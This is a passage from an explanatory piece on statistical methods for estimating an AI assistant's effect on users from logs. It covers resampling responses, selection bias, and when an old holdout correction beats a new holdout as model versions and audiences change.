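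If the analyst can't get the probabilities from the system, they can resubmit each saved message repeatedly and count how often the response is friendly. The repeated runs must use the same model version, instructions and settings as the original. Athey and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the repeated responses with the ones users saw. If 70% of the repeated responses to a group of messages are friendly, about 70% of the original responses should be too. The analyst also has to drop messages that nearly always get the same kind of response, since they provide almost no random variation.

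This method measures the effect of a response feature as the model produces it, so if friendly responses also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of the extra length. A company deciding whether to steer the model towards friendlier responses may want that combined estimate. But everyone in the data received a response, so the method can't estimate the effect of having the assistant or the bias in a log-based estimate of that effect.

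Analysts can still use the unshown responses to detect selection in ordinary logs. A response that nobody saw can't change behaviour. If its friendliness predicts what users did next, after adjusting for the friendliness of the response they saw, different kinds of users or messages get different kinds of responses.

### When a correction is better than a new holdout

Correcting the log-based estimate with an old holdout can be more accurate than using a small new holdout if the bias has changed little. In the documents example, the additive correction has a standard error of about 0.26 documents, compared with 0.60 for a new holdout of 300 people. The correction is more accurate on average as long as the bias has moved by less than 0.54 documents (√(0.60² − 0.26²)), so the bias must still be between about 0.2 and 1.3. But if the company can run a new holdout of 2,000, that is better because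 it is at least as precise and doesn't depend on the old bias.

The bias can drift quickly. If each release typically moves it by 0.3 documents in an unpredictable direction, the typical drift after four releases is 0.6 (0.3 × √4). Even the holdout of 300 would then be more accurate. Anthropic's usage data cover five versions of Claude in 14 months, so an assistant can change models four times in just over a year.

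The bias depends on who uses the assistant and why, so a new audience changes it, though a better model may not. If an assistant's early adopters are unusually keen, as Chou and colleagues suspect of Netflix's, a correction measured in the launch month would subtract too much once ordinary users join. A new capability can also change the bias. When a coding assistant goes from finishing lines to completing whole tasks, developers may start using it for large projects, and the old holdout doesn't measure how those projects would have gone without the assistant.

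Control outcomes can give an early warning that the old correction no longer holds. If assistant users previously received 5% more client requests than matched non-users and now receive 15% more, the company should stop using that correction. A gap that stays at 5% is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a change in something unrelated to client requests.

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from advertising, schools and job training. In the work closest to AI assistants, Athey, Imbens and Ji demonstrate their method on simulated loan appeals, and Jin and Syrgkanis use partly simulated data in their test. Neither study shows how well a bias estimate from one version of a real assistant predicts the bias for a later version. A company could test this by running holdouts for two successive releases, using the bias measured in the first to correct the log-based estimate for the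 second, and comparing the corrected estimate with the second holdout's result.
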